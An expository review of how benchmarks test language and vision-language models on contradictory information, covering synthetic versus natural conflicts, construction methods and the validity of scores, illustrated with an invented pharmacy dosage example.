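# What synthetic and naturally occurring conflicts show about the reliability of AI models

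## What a conflict benchmark is and what its score is meant to show

A benchmark is a set of test items together with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers run several models on the same items and compare the scores. The items of a conflict benchmark contain contradictions between two documents, between a caption and a photograph, or between a document and what the model learned in training. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that learn to produce text in reply to a prompt by training on very large collections of text. Some also take images.

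Two pieces of information conflict if they cannot both be true under one reading of the question. A daily limit of one gram for children does not conflict with a limit of three grams for adults once the question specifies the patient. Some benchmarks use a broader definition. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes "semantic conflicts", in which two people share a name, such as one Elon Musk who studied at the University of Pennsylvania and another who studied at Carnegie Mellon. Under the stricter definition these are ambiguities, and they disappear once the question identifies the person.

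Research on knowledge conflicts grew out of work on question answering, according to the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in passages with other names and found that models tended to stick to what they had learned. A year later Chen and colleagues found that models mostly followed the passages. Xu and colleagues concluded that no fixed rule determines whether a model follows the text or what it has learned, although it is more likely to follow text that is coherent and convincing. A test's results therefore depend heavily on where its contradictions come from. Most existing datasets contain contradictions made for the purpose, as *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) notes, but some more recent ones take theirs from Wikipedia articles.

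### Two leaflets, two doses

The following case is invented. A pharmacy runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions from the pharmacy's files. A customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The correct limit is three grams; the manufacturer lowered it from four some years ago. The assistant receives one source with a limit of three grams and another with a limit of four. The disagreement can come about in several ways:

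- An outdated leaflet. Nobody removed the old leaflet from the files when the new one arrived. The contradiction existed before anyone thought of testing the assistant, which makes it a natural conflict.
- An edited leaflet. A tester copies the current leaflet and changes "three" to "four". This is a synthetic conflict, and the technique is entity substitution: replacing the answer in a real passage with another of the same type.
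- A photographed box. The customer's photograph shows a box with "three grams" printed on it, and a tester attaches a written description that gives the figure as four. This is an image-text conflict, also synthetic.

The wrong answer is four grams in all three cases, and a customer who follows it takes a third more than the limit. Even so, an assistant may not do equally well on all three. The outdated leaflet has an old date and perhaps an old layout, which could help a careful reader recognize that it is outdated. The edited copy differs from the current leaflet only in one number. With the box, the assistant has to read small print in a photograph before it can compare anything.

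### Where the contradiction sits

The assistant works by retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This lets the model use newer information without changing its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model's parametric answer is the one it gives without any documents.

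In a context-memory conflict, a supplied document contradicts the model's parametric answer, the one it learned in training. If the assistant learned "four grams" from texts older than the change and the search returns only the current leaflet, the leaflet is right. But the leaflet is wrong if the assistant learned "three grams" and the search returns only the edited version. Xu and colleagues separate these two causes, outdated training and misinformation, because they call for opposite responses. A tester who records only whether the answer matched the leaflet would give a matching answer the same mark in both cases.

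Whether a document contradicts a model's parametric answer depends on the model, so the same set of edited leaflets produces more conflicts for one model than for another. Xu and colleagues advise testers to find out first what each model knows and to use only the matching items.

In an inter-context conflict, two documents supplied to the model contradict each other, like the two leaflets, so the conflict doesn't depend on what the model already knows. The category has expanded as AI systems have developed. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) treats conflict between an agent's memory and its skills (its stored procedures) as a special case in which neither source has priority over the other.

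A model's own answers can also contradict each other. The customer asks "How much can I take in a day?" and is told three grams, then asks "What is the maximum daily dose?" and is told four, with no leaflet involved. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces such intra-memory conflicts mainly to contradictions in the training data and counts only two notable earlier studies of them. A tester cannot create these conflicts by editing a document. Su and colleagues created them by further training three models on mixtures of original and altered text.

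*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) formally defines image-text conflict as inconsistent information in the visual and textual inputs that puts the model in a dilemma about the answer. The text may presuppose a cat when the image contains only a dog, or it may place the same objects in a different relation. The false description of the medicine box resembles the items in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), for which researchers prompted a model to invent one or two sentences, such as a caption or label, that could plausibly accompany a photograph but supported a different answer from the image.

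### Four behaviours that count as reliable

Papers on conflict share the word "reliable" and attach it to at least four different behaviours.

In question answering over documents, the model is usually meant to follow the supplied text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final, which has Argentina stored as world champions. If the prompt contains the news that Spain won, the model should follow the prompt.

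When the supplied text may be false or hostile, the aim is for the model to keep a correct stored answer. The edited leaflet and a web page planted to mislead are both examples.

To choose the better-supported source, the assistant would weigh the evidence for each. It would prefer the leaflet with the later date, or the manufacturer's own leaflet over an anonymous copy.

A model that reports the disagreement leaves the decision to the user. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) splits this reporting into three tasks: identifying that a conflict exists, locating it in the text, and giving a distinct answer for each side. *Who's Who* (2024) sets a stricter standard, hypothesising that an ideal model should recognise a conflict even if the prompt doesn't hint at one.

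The same response can pass a test with one of these aims and fail a test with another. For example, an assistant whose parametric answer is three grams might receive only the edited leaflet, which gives four. Answering "four grams" passes a test of following the text but fails a test of keeping a correct answer, and answering "three grams" does the reverse. "The leaflet gives four grams, but the usual limit is three; please ask the pharmacist" passes a test of reporting the conflict, but may fail the other two if the scoring program looks for one exact answer. If the input also includes the current leaflet, "three grams" alone passes a test of choosing the better-supported answer but fails the test of reporting.

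Some scores have no place for a report at all. Su and colleagues use a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose that in 100 trials with the edited leaflet, the model answers "three grams" 30 times, answers "four grams" 50 times and points out the disagreement 20 times. The ratio is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, because it excludes the 20 responses that point out the disagreement. This is a reasonable measure of which source prevails when the model picks one, but it would be a poor measure of safety at the pharmacy counter.

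*CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of contradictions between images and text, avoids the problem by counting separately how often a model reports the conflict, follows the image, follows the text or gives another answer. InternVL 1.5, a 2024 model that is now outdated, reported the conflict in 17% of cases and followed the text in 54%. The most comparable newer figure comes from *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), whose main task is to estimate where a photograph was taken despite misleading text in the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, recognised 35.2% of the conflicts, compared with 13.9% for the older GPT-4o mini. The two tests differ too much for the gap between 17% and 35% to measure progress.

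*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) shows most clearly how far the verdict depends on the chosen behaviour. The experiment kept the underlying facts constant and changed what the task required. In one task, the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of December 2025, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. In another task, the model had to use only the passage, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its stored answer. The same model therefore relied too much on the passage in the first task and too little in the second. The first task counts the model's stored answer as correct, though it is one of two answers that the source datasets accept, so the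 task measures persistence more than correctness.

The person or program scoring the responses can switch to a different definition of a correct response without notice. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether someone can treat a toothache at home. The supplied passage says yes and recommends sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated this advice, which was correct under the test's rule that responses should agree with the passage. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Readers may well agree with GPT-4o about the danger, but its score is still wrong as a measure of whether the model followed the passage. On 50 responses, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed at 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts chance agreement, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.90.

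### Three questions inside the word "synthetic"

When a paper describes its data as synthetic, the word may answer any of three separate questions.

1. Who wrote the passages, a person or a program?
2. How did the disagreement arise? Did it exist already, or did someone create it for the test?
3. How did the researchers select the items? Did they look for cases that make models fail?

Whether a person or a model wrote a passage is independent of whether the conflict is natural or synthetic. If the manufacturer had drafted its old leaflet with a language model, the passage would be machine-written but the conflict would still be natural. A human wrote every word of the tester's edited copy, yet that conflict is synthetic. The table of datasets in the survey by Xu and colleagues has a single column for how researchers crafted the conflicts, with three values: substitution, generation by a model,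 and human annotation. A dataset of contradictions from Wikipedia falls under human annotation, which shows who did the work but not where the disagreement came from.

Keeping the questions apart also matters when reading results. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the plausible contradictions came from two existing datasets of real disagreements, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by degrading a passage. The conflicts behind the drop to 33.7% and the milder drop to 71.8% therefore differ in both plausibility and authorship. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that model-edited items may contain artefacts, traces of the editing that let a model respond without dealing with the conflict.

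An item is "adversarial" if someone wrote or selected it because it makes models fail. This term is also used loosely. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) describes its false image labels as adversarially sampled, but they are drawn uniformly at random from all the wrong labels. The table below lists these items as unselected because the sampling doesn't depend on whether models fail.

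| | Adversarial | Unselected |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | *SIGNPOST-Bench*: misleading text added to photographs of places to throw off the model's estimate | *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*: an image with a randomly drawn false label |
| Natural | Invented: out of all the outdated leaflets in the pharmacy's files, the tester keeps those on which the assistant gave the wrong dose | Invented: the tester keeps every outdated leaflet in the files, whatever the assistant answered |

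How a benchmark's conflicts are selected can affect the score much more than whether they are natural or synthetic. Suppose the files hold 1,000 pairs of outdated and current leaflets, and the assistant gets 50 of them wrong. It scores 95% on the full set but zero on a test made of the 50 failures, even though all the conflicts in that test are natural. A competing assistant that fails on a different 50 pairs could score near 100% on the same test without being any better. Adversarial items are useful for finding out what goes wrong, but a score on them doesn't estimate how often it goes wrong.

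### From these items to the system in use

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases, models and settings outside the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows the psychometrician Michael Kane in treating validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the dataset. The same score can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one, which needs more support.

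Suppose a tester edits 200 leaflets and the assistant responds acceptably to 180 of them, again an invented result. Four claims of increasing reach might follow:

1. The assistant handled 90% of these 200 items.
2. It would handle about 90% of all leaflets edited in this way.
3. It has the ability to deal with contradictions between documents.
4. The pharmacy's customers will get reliable answers when the files disagree.

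The claim about these 200 items holds only if the scoring is right, and the toothache case shows that we can't assume it is.

Extending the result to all leaflets of this kind requires a representative sample. If the 200 are a random draw, the usual 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. That margin covers only sampling error, not the effect of the question's wording, which can matter far more. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on prompts that state a false fact, such as London being the capital of Poland, and then ask for the true one. With the same model and false statement, rephrasing the request changed the rate of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points in their results (their abstract gives 80). They warn that studies using a single template and a single dataset risk overstating how widely their conclusions apply.

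Construct validity matters for the claim about an ability, because a model can produce the desired response for the wrong reason. In the same experiments, the smaller models almost always gave the false name from the prompt when asked who wrote a book. When Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors correctly. These models had no stored answer to give up, so their use of the false name doesn't show a strong tendency to follow the text. They are old and small. The newer Ministral-3 base models recalled up to 78% of the facts across all six kinds in the study, so a test of this sort produces more real conflicts with them.

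A benchmark's scores can also depend more on its format than on its subject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. The formats were multiple choice, free response scored by exact matching, and free response judged by a language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. The analysis did not control for general ability, which could raise a strong model's score on every test and may therefore explain some of the similarity between rankings on different concepts. Still, anyone building a multiple-choice conflict benchmark has reason to check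 whether it ranks models differently from other multiple-choice tests.

The claim about the pharmacy's customers depends on external validity, meaning whether the benchmark result holds for the live assistant. A score of 180 out of 200 doesn't show this. The live assistant's search program may never fetch the second leaflet, and customers phrase questions in their own way. Perhaps one question in a hundred involves a conflict, and most of those conflicts may involve old leaflets, with hardly any involving edited ones.

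### How often benchmark papers make the case

The largest check on these matters is a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters*. They started from 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored responses and what evidence was given for its claims. One of the benchmarks was WikiContradict, which Hou and colleagues built in 2024 from contradictions on Wikipedia.

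Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Reliability under conflict" has four meanings, so its definition would be contested too. Constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 47.5%, researchers generated synthetic examples to enlarge the test. Bean and colleagues warn that the items may then no longer represent the task, and they recommend random or stratified sampling. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of these papers cannot tell whether a three-point difference is real or noise.

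Of the benchmarks in the review, 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. The review also gives a figure of 31.2% for comparison with a more realistic setting, but according to its appendix, this includes 119 benchmarks that reviewers judged to be realistic already. Only 23 compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, and 308 made no such comparison.

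In the review, two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a kappa-type scale. The corpus ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so its percentages may not hold for conflict benchmarks. But a count of 23 is small enough that moderate disagreement between coders would hardly change the conclusion that very few benchmark builders had tested whether their results carry over to a more realistic setting.

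## How synthetic contradictions are made

How far a test's results generalize depends partly on how researchers made its contradictions. They began by swapping one name in a real passage. Later they wrote whole passages, edited networks of facts, invented the people and products that the facts concern, and attached false captions to photographs. Each method changes one part of the item and keeps the rest constant, so only that change can explain a difference in the model's responses.

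The pharmacy's question, "What is the maximum daily dose?", can illustrate three of these methods. Suppose the current leaflet reads, "Adults may take up to three grams a day, which is six tablets of 500 milligrams," and the assistant's parametric answer is also three grams.

### Swapping the answer in a real passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated entity substitution. They start with a question, its correct answer and a passage that contains the answer, and proceed as follows:

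1. Software that recognises names checks whether the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It drops the question if the answer is none of these.
2. A program draws another answer of the same type at random from the same dataset.
3. The program replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage with the new one.
4. The researchers test the model with both versions of the passage and count only the questions that it answered correctly with the original.

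In one item, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. In the pharmacy's leaflet, "three grams" becomes "four grams". The question and all the other words stay the same, so if the assistant now answers "four grams", the swap caused the change. An answer of "three grams" is harder to interpret. The assistant may have relied on what it learned in training, or on the edited leaflet itself, which still mentions six tablets of 500 milligrams, a total of three grams.

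This study introduced the memorisation ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. In one result, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio was 17 ÷ 64, or about 27%. The remaining 36% of responses matched neither answer.

These results are now dated. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google model from 2019, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. The share of substitute answers rarely exceeded half for the version trained on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. That version gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, the ratio also rose with model size, from under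 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers didn't. So the stored answers that competed with the passage came largely from training on this question set, and much less from the general knowledge T5 had learned beforehand.

Longpre and colleagues also tried a substitution that creates no conflict, such as replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". Both names are correct, yet the model gave some other response at least 15% of the time. Some of these responses were correct but worded in a way that exact matching rejected. Still, the result shows that an edit can change a model's answer without contradicting anything, and this may explain some of the "neither" responses in the conflict tests.

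Human graders found the substitute answer grammatical in 84% of edited passages, compared with 98% for the original answers. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of edited passages and 91% of originals. The five answer types are also so broad that, for a question about the number of farmers in the United States, the program replaced "3.2 million" with "1000 sq metres", since both count as numbers. The model answered "757,900", a figure for agricultural workers in the same passage.

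### From one passage to a hundred

A search program usually returns more than one document. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, therefore supplied up to 100 passages per question and replaced the answer in all of them. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that processes each passage separately and combines them when it writes the answer. On Natural Questions, the ratio depended on the number of passages as follows:

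| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% |

On the same version of the question set, the ratio fell from 14.1% to 3.6%. The 27% that Longpre and colleagues found came from a different version, so it isn't the right starting point for this comparison. The number of passages in the test doesn't explain the drop, because a model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when tested with one.

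The explanation is how often the retrieved passages contained the correct answer during training. A single passage contained it for 48.5% of the questions, and a set of 100 contained it for 88.7%. A model that can nearly always find the answer in its passages learns to copy from them. This agrees with an experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which the ratio rose when they trained the model on less relevant passages. The apparent general tendency to rely on stored answers came largely from poor search results during training.

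A low ratio doesn't show that the model reads carefully, though. Chen and colleagues also left the answer in place and either negated the verb or put it in the future tense. When "the 1995 Bills won" became "the 1995 Bills did not win", for example, the passage no longer supported the answer "1995". Even when they edited every sentence containing the answer in all 100 passages, the model still gave the original answer to 71% of the questions after negation and 87% after the change to the future tense. It seems to have looked for a date or name of the right type and copied it. A model that does this would also do very well on a test of following substituted names.

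Chen and colleagues then edited only some of the passages, which turns a context-memory conflict into an inter-context conflict. When they put the substitute in a random half of the passages that had contained the answer, the model gave the original answer to 52% of the questions and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the figures were 59% and 15%. They concluded that the model used its stored knowledge to choose between the two answers. The model may also have favored the original answers because the substitutes fitted their passages badly. In the appendix, its preference for the original answer was weaker when the alternative was more realistic, such as one taken from an outdated version of Wikipedia.

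### Passages written to contradict the model

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that clumsy edits give models a reason to distrust the passage. In their example, a passage names London as the capital of the United States and lists the Washington Monument among its landmarks. They replaced the editing with a procedure that produces a complete new passage:

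1. Ask the model a question without any documents, and have it give both an answer and the background that supports it. Drop the questions to which it replies that it doesn't know.
2. Choose a different answer by rule, and have ChatGPT write a passage in support of it.
3. Use another model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, to check that each passage supports its answer. In 200 cases checked by hand, its judgement was right 99% of the time.
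4. Give the tested model the background that it wrote in the first step and ask again. Drop the question if the answer changes, because the first answer was not stable.

In the pharmacy example, ChatGPT would write a new leaflet: "Adults may take up to four grams a day, as two tablets of 500 milligrams four times a day." The number of tablets now matches the false limit, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that the original limit was three grams.

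PopQA, the larger of the two question sets, has 14,267 questions about people, places and works. The checks left 7,945 for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4. They ensure that every passage contradicts something the tested model has stored. But they also mean that the two models answer different sets of questions, which may partly explain any difference between their ratings.

Xie and colleagues also kept questions on which the stored answer was wrong, and for these they used the true answer as the counter-answer. On PopQA, ChatGPT's stored answers were right 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4% of the time. Switching to the passage's answer is therefore a mistake on some items and a correction on others, but the memorisation ratio counts both the same way.

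Passages with a swapped name and passages written by ChatGPT were tested on the same PopQA questions, with the contradicting passage as the only evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to keep their stored answers when the passage contained a swapped name, although they were instructed to use the passage. They readily accepted the passages that ChatGPT had written. When ChatGPT received both its own background text and the opposing passage, it gave the stored answer in 42.7% of cases and the counter-answer in 56.7%, a memorisation ratio of 43%. With only the opposing passage, the ratio was significantly lower.

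This casts doubt on the 2021 finding that models stick to what they have learned. Part of that tendency may have come from passages that contradicted themselves. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also used swapped names and found very little of the tendency. The models also differed, in that T5 had been trained on the question set, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 had only been given instructions.

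The comparison also doesn't isolate coherence, because the written passages contain more invented support than the edited ones. For example, the written passage that names the town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France mentions a royal palace and an official government website. When Xie and colleagues cut the opposing passage down to the counter-answer alone and left ChatGPT's own text intact, the share of counter-answers fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Measuring the effect of coherence alone would require keeping the amount of supporting detail the same.

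The balance of evidence also mattered. When GPT-4 had a passage supporting each side, its memorisation ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular entities. Both models are now outdated. In the closest recent result, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, was far worse at ignoring plausible contradictions than implausible ones. Their task was different, but persuasive text still had the stronger effect.

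### Conflicts by cause, in the millions

Once a language model writes the passages, a dataset can grow almost without limit. For *CONFLICTBANK*, Su and colleagues extracted 2,863,205 claims from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, such as Elon Musk to Tesla through "chief executive of". They altered the claims to imitate three causes of conflict:

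- For misinformation, they replaced the object with another of the same type.
- For changes over time, they also added a future period, as in a claim that Musk heads Google in 2035.
- For ambiguity, they replaced the object and gave the subject a new description, so that the name belongs to a different person.

Meta's Llama 3 70B then wrote supporting passages in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. Su and colleagues removed refusals, passages that did not support their claims, and pairs that did not contradict each other. They used a classifier to check for contradiction, and it was right in over 95% of 200 cases inspected by hand. The result was 7,453,853 claim-passage pairs and 553,117 questions.

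All twelve models tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024, had memorisation ratios below 50% when given only the altered passage and above 50% when also given an original passage. The pattern Xie and colleagues found in ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore also appeared in smaller open models.

With both passages present, larger models in the same series gave the stored answer less often, the opposite of the effect in the T5 experiments. The ratio for Llama 2 dropped by 5.12 points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by another 6.37 points at 70 billion. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because T5 had received a single edited passage after training on the question set. But they show that it isn't safe to generalise from either method that larger models give the stored answer more often.

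When the altered passage was the only one provided, the models gave the stored answer less often for changes over time and ambiguity than for misinformation. Su and colleagues took this as a sign that subtle conflicts confuse models more than plain errors do. A simpler possible explanation is that models have less reason to reject a passage that doesn't contradict the stored answer. Musk can head Tesla now and Google in 2035, and two people can share a name, so neither case is a conflict under the strict definition.

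The collection was also large enough for Su and colleagues to vary what a model learns. They gave each model 1.06 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of further training and changed only the proportion of altered text, which was zero in one version. When a third of the text was altered, the rate at which Mistral-7B gave the original answers without any documents fell by 37.6%. The models still answered as well as before when the prompt included the original passage, so the training had damaged the stored answers but not the models' ability to use a document.

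### Contradictions that take several steps to see

In all the examples so far, one sentence directly contradicts another. Some contradictions appear only when a reader combines several statements. For *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) made such cases from a knowledge graph, a network in which points represent people, places or things and labelled lines represent the relations between them.

Researchers started with Wikidata5M, a graph of about 20 million facts, and selected 46 of its 825 relations that were clear enough to contradict and suited to chains of reasoning. A program picked a random fact and collected neighbouring facts into a small network of at most 15 lines. Given this network and three checked examples, OpenAI's o3-mini proposed facts that conflict with the starting fact. Researchers discarded trivial or incoherent proposals. GPT-4o mini then turned the original and altered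 networks into two texts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the conversion.

One example in the prompt starts from the fact that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. The altered version replaces this fact with two statements: Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, and Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. Neither contradicts the original fact by itself. To see the conflict, a reader has to combine them and know that a municipality belongs to only one state.

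The finished benchmark has 1,080 pairs of texts. In 492 of them the conflicts involve a single relation, and in 588 they require several steps. Each pair contains one to four conflicts. Because the makers know the structure of each pair, they can vary the number of steps and the number of conflicts separately and observe the effect of each.

Lee and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, on two tasks. The models detected a conflict in 64.5% of cases on average but located every conflicting statement in only 40.5%. GPT-4o mini had the best scores, 83.6% and 55.0%. Contradictions that took several steps were harder on both tasks. When a pair contained more conflicts, the models were more likely to detect a conflict but less likely to locate them all.

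In a test of two models, asking the models to work in stages, rather than to answer a simple yes-or-no question, raised detection by up to 39 percentage points. A low score on the simple question therefore partly reflects how the tester asked.

Every pair in *MAGIC* contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would get a perfect detection score. OpenAI's o1, which is built for extended reasoning, detected only 68.1% of the conflicts and often reported none in ambiguous cases. GPT-4o mini may rank higher because it is better at finding contradictions, or because it reports them more readily. Control items, matched pairs of texts without a conflict, would be needed to tell which. The task of locating the conflict gives some protection, because a model can't complete it by answering "yes" to everything.

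### Invented products and invented sources

When two documents disagree, a model's stored knowledge can determine which one it favours. To test whether models prefer a government agency to a social media user as a source, researchers have to remove this influence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) does so by using invented people, places, organisations, products and other entities.

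In the pharmacy example, the customer would ask about an invented painkiller called Ostravil. One table gives a maximum daily dose of 3 grams and another gives 3.5. No model has learned a dose for Ostravil, and both figures are plausible. A tester can attribute one table to a medicines agency and the other to an anonymous account, then swap the two sources.

Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional entities from an earlier dataset, NeoQA, and made alternative values for details such as a person's date of birth or an organisation's headquarters. They changed most numbers by up to 20%, and drew other values from lists or had a language model suggest them. One of them checked all the alternatives by hand, and they removed any proper noun with an English Wikipedia article. This left 7,440 conflicting pairs. The sources were fictional newspapers, government agencies, social media users and named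 individuals. Both sides of every conflict appeared as tables in the same format, so writing style could not influence a model's choice between them.

Each model first chose between two tables without sources, and then between the same tables with sources. The measure is the change in the probability that the model assigns to an answer:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

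In an invented example, the probability of "3 grams" rises from 52% to 70% when the agency's name appears above the table with that figure and the anonymous account's name appears above the other table. The preference for the agency is the difference, 18 percentage points. Subtracting the initial 52% removes any preference for the number itself. Schuster and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

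The tests covered 13 openly available models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, government ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last, and 11 of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

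Repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the preference for a more credible one. Additional training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The experiment did not test web pages, but the result suggests that an agent that collects five copies of the same false claim from the web could give it more weight than a single official statement.

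Even when the models could reply that the question can't be answered, most of them still chose a side in the majority of cases. Without sources, Qwen2.5-7B gave that reply a probability of only 2.0%, although it had no basis for preferring either table. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them.

Only the source label differed, so the design supports the conclusion that the label changed the choice. The design cannot measure accuracy, because Ostravil has no true maximum dose and preferring the agency is therefore neither correct nor incorrect. The study was designed to measure the associations that models learn in training for words such as "agency" and "Herald". Real publications also have their own reputations, which may strengthen or weaken the pattern.

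### False captions on real photographs

The simplest way to make an image and its caption contradict each other is to change the caption. *CLASH* does this with MS COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes with captions written by people. It leaves the photographs unchanged because editing them would often leave unnatural marks that could reveal the conflict.

Gemini 2.5 Flash altered one object or one objective attribute in each caption, for example by changing "snowboarder" to "skier" or "orange" to "blue". It then wrote a question about the altered element and three answers: one that fits the photograph, one that fits the caption and one that fits neither. The correct answer is a fourth option, that the information conflicts. Neither source counts as the authority, unlike in tests where the photograph is always right.

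Automatic checks compared the changed words with both captions and removed synonyms, subjective attributes such as "beautiful" and unclear questions. About half of the roughly 30,000 generated items survived as training material. People inspected the separate test set, which has 655 altered objects and 634 altered attributes. The multiple-choice results show how differently models fail:

| Model | Reported the conflict | Followed the photograph | Followed the caption |
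|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InstructBLIP (T5-XXL) | 63.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

The four GPT and Gemini models in this comparison all date from 2025. The two smaller commercial models scored low because they answered the question without mentioning that the caption contradicted the photograph, although their answers followed the photograph in at least 69% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had also carried out many of the automatic checks on these items, so it could evidently help to check a contradiction when the prompt pointed to the changed words, but it rarely reported one without being asked.

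Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raised LLaVA-1.5 7B from 0% to 77%. A low initial score therefore does not prove that a model lacks the capacity to detect such conflicts. But the 77% is hard to interpret without consistent captions, meaning captions that match their photographs. If every training example contains a conflict, a model can learn to choose the conflict option regardless of the image. Adding consistent captions to the training data discourages this strategy, because the model then gets those examples wrong. Adding them to the test shows how often the model reports a conflict where there is none. The same caution applies to the 63.9% for InstructBLIP, a 2023 model that scored far above GPT-4.1 mini on items where the correct option was always the conflict.

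### What construction does well

Testers who construct a contradiction have a record of what they changed. In *CLASH*, this is a pair of words, and in *MAGIC* it is a set of facts in a graph. A program can often use this record to score the responses, and testers can check whether the model found the right sentence as well as whether it noticed a problem. The record doesn't always contain the truth, as the invented painkiller shows. With two disagreeing web pages, someone first has to establish where they disagree and which is right.

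Altering a source also produces matched pairs. The assistant can answer the same question with the original leaflet and with the altered one, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the wording of the prompt explains a difference between the answers. For photographs, the original caption is already available as a control. Natural conflicts rarely come with a version in which the two sources agree and everything else is the same.

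Matched pairs let researchers attribute an effect to a cause. Schuster and colleagues could attribute a shift in probability to the source label, and Su and colleagues could attribute a loss of stored answers to the altered training text. But the cause is always the whole edit, including any part the researcher didn't intend. A generated passage may be more coherent than an edited one, but it is also more detailed and may carry traces of the model that wrote it.

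Generating conflicts in large numbers lets researchers compare many kinds and train models on them. Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages equal to a quarter of the original training set. The memorisation ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the training also helped where no names had been swapped. A larger dataset doesn't correct a flaw that its passages share, though. If Llama 3 70B has a habit that gives its false passages away, that habit will still be present in a set of seven million.

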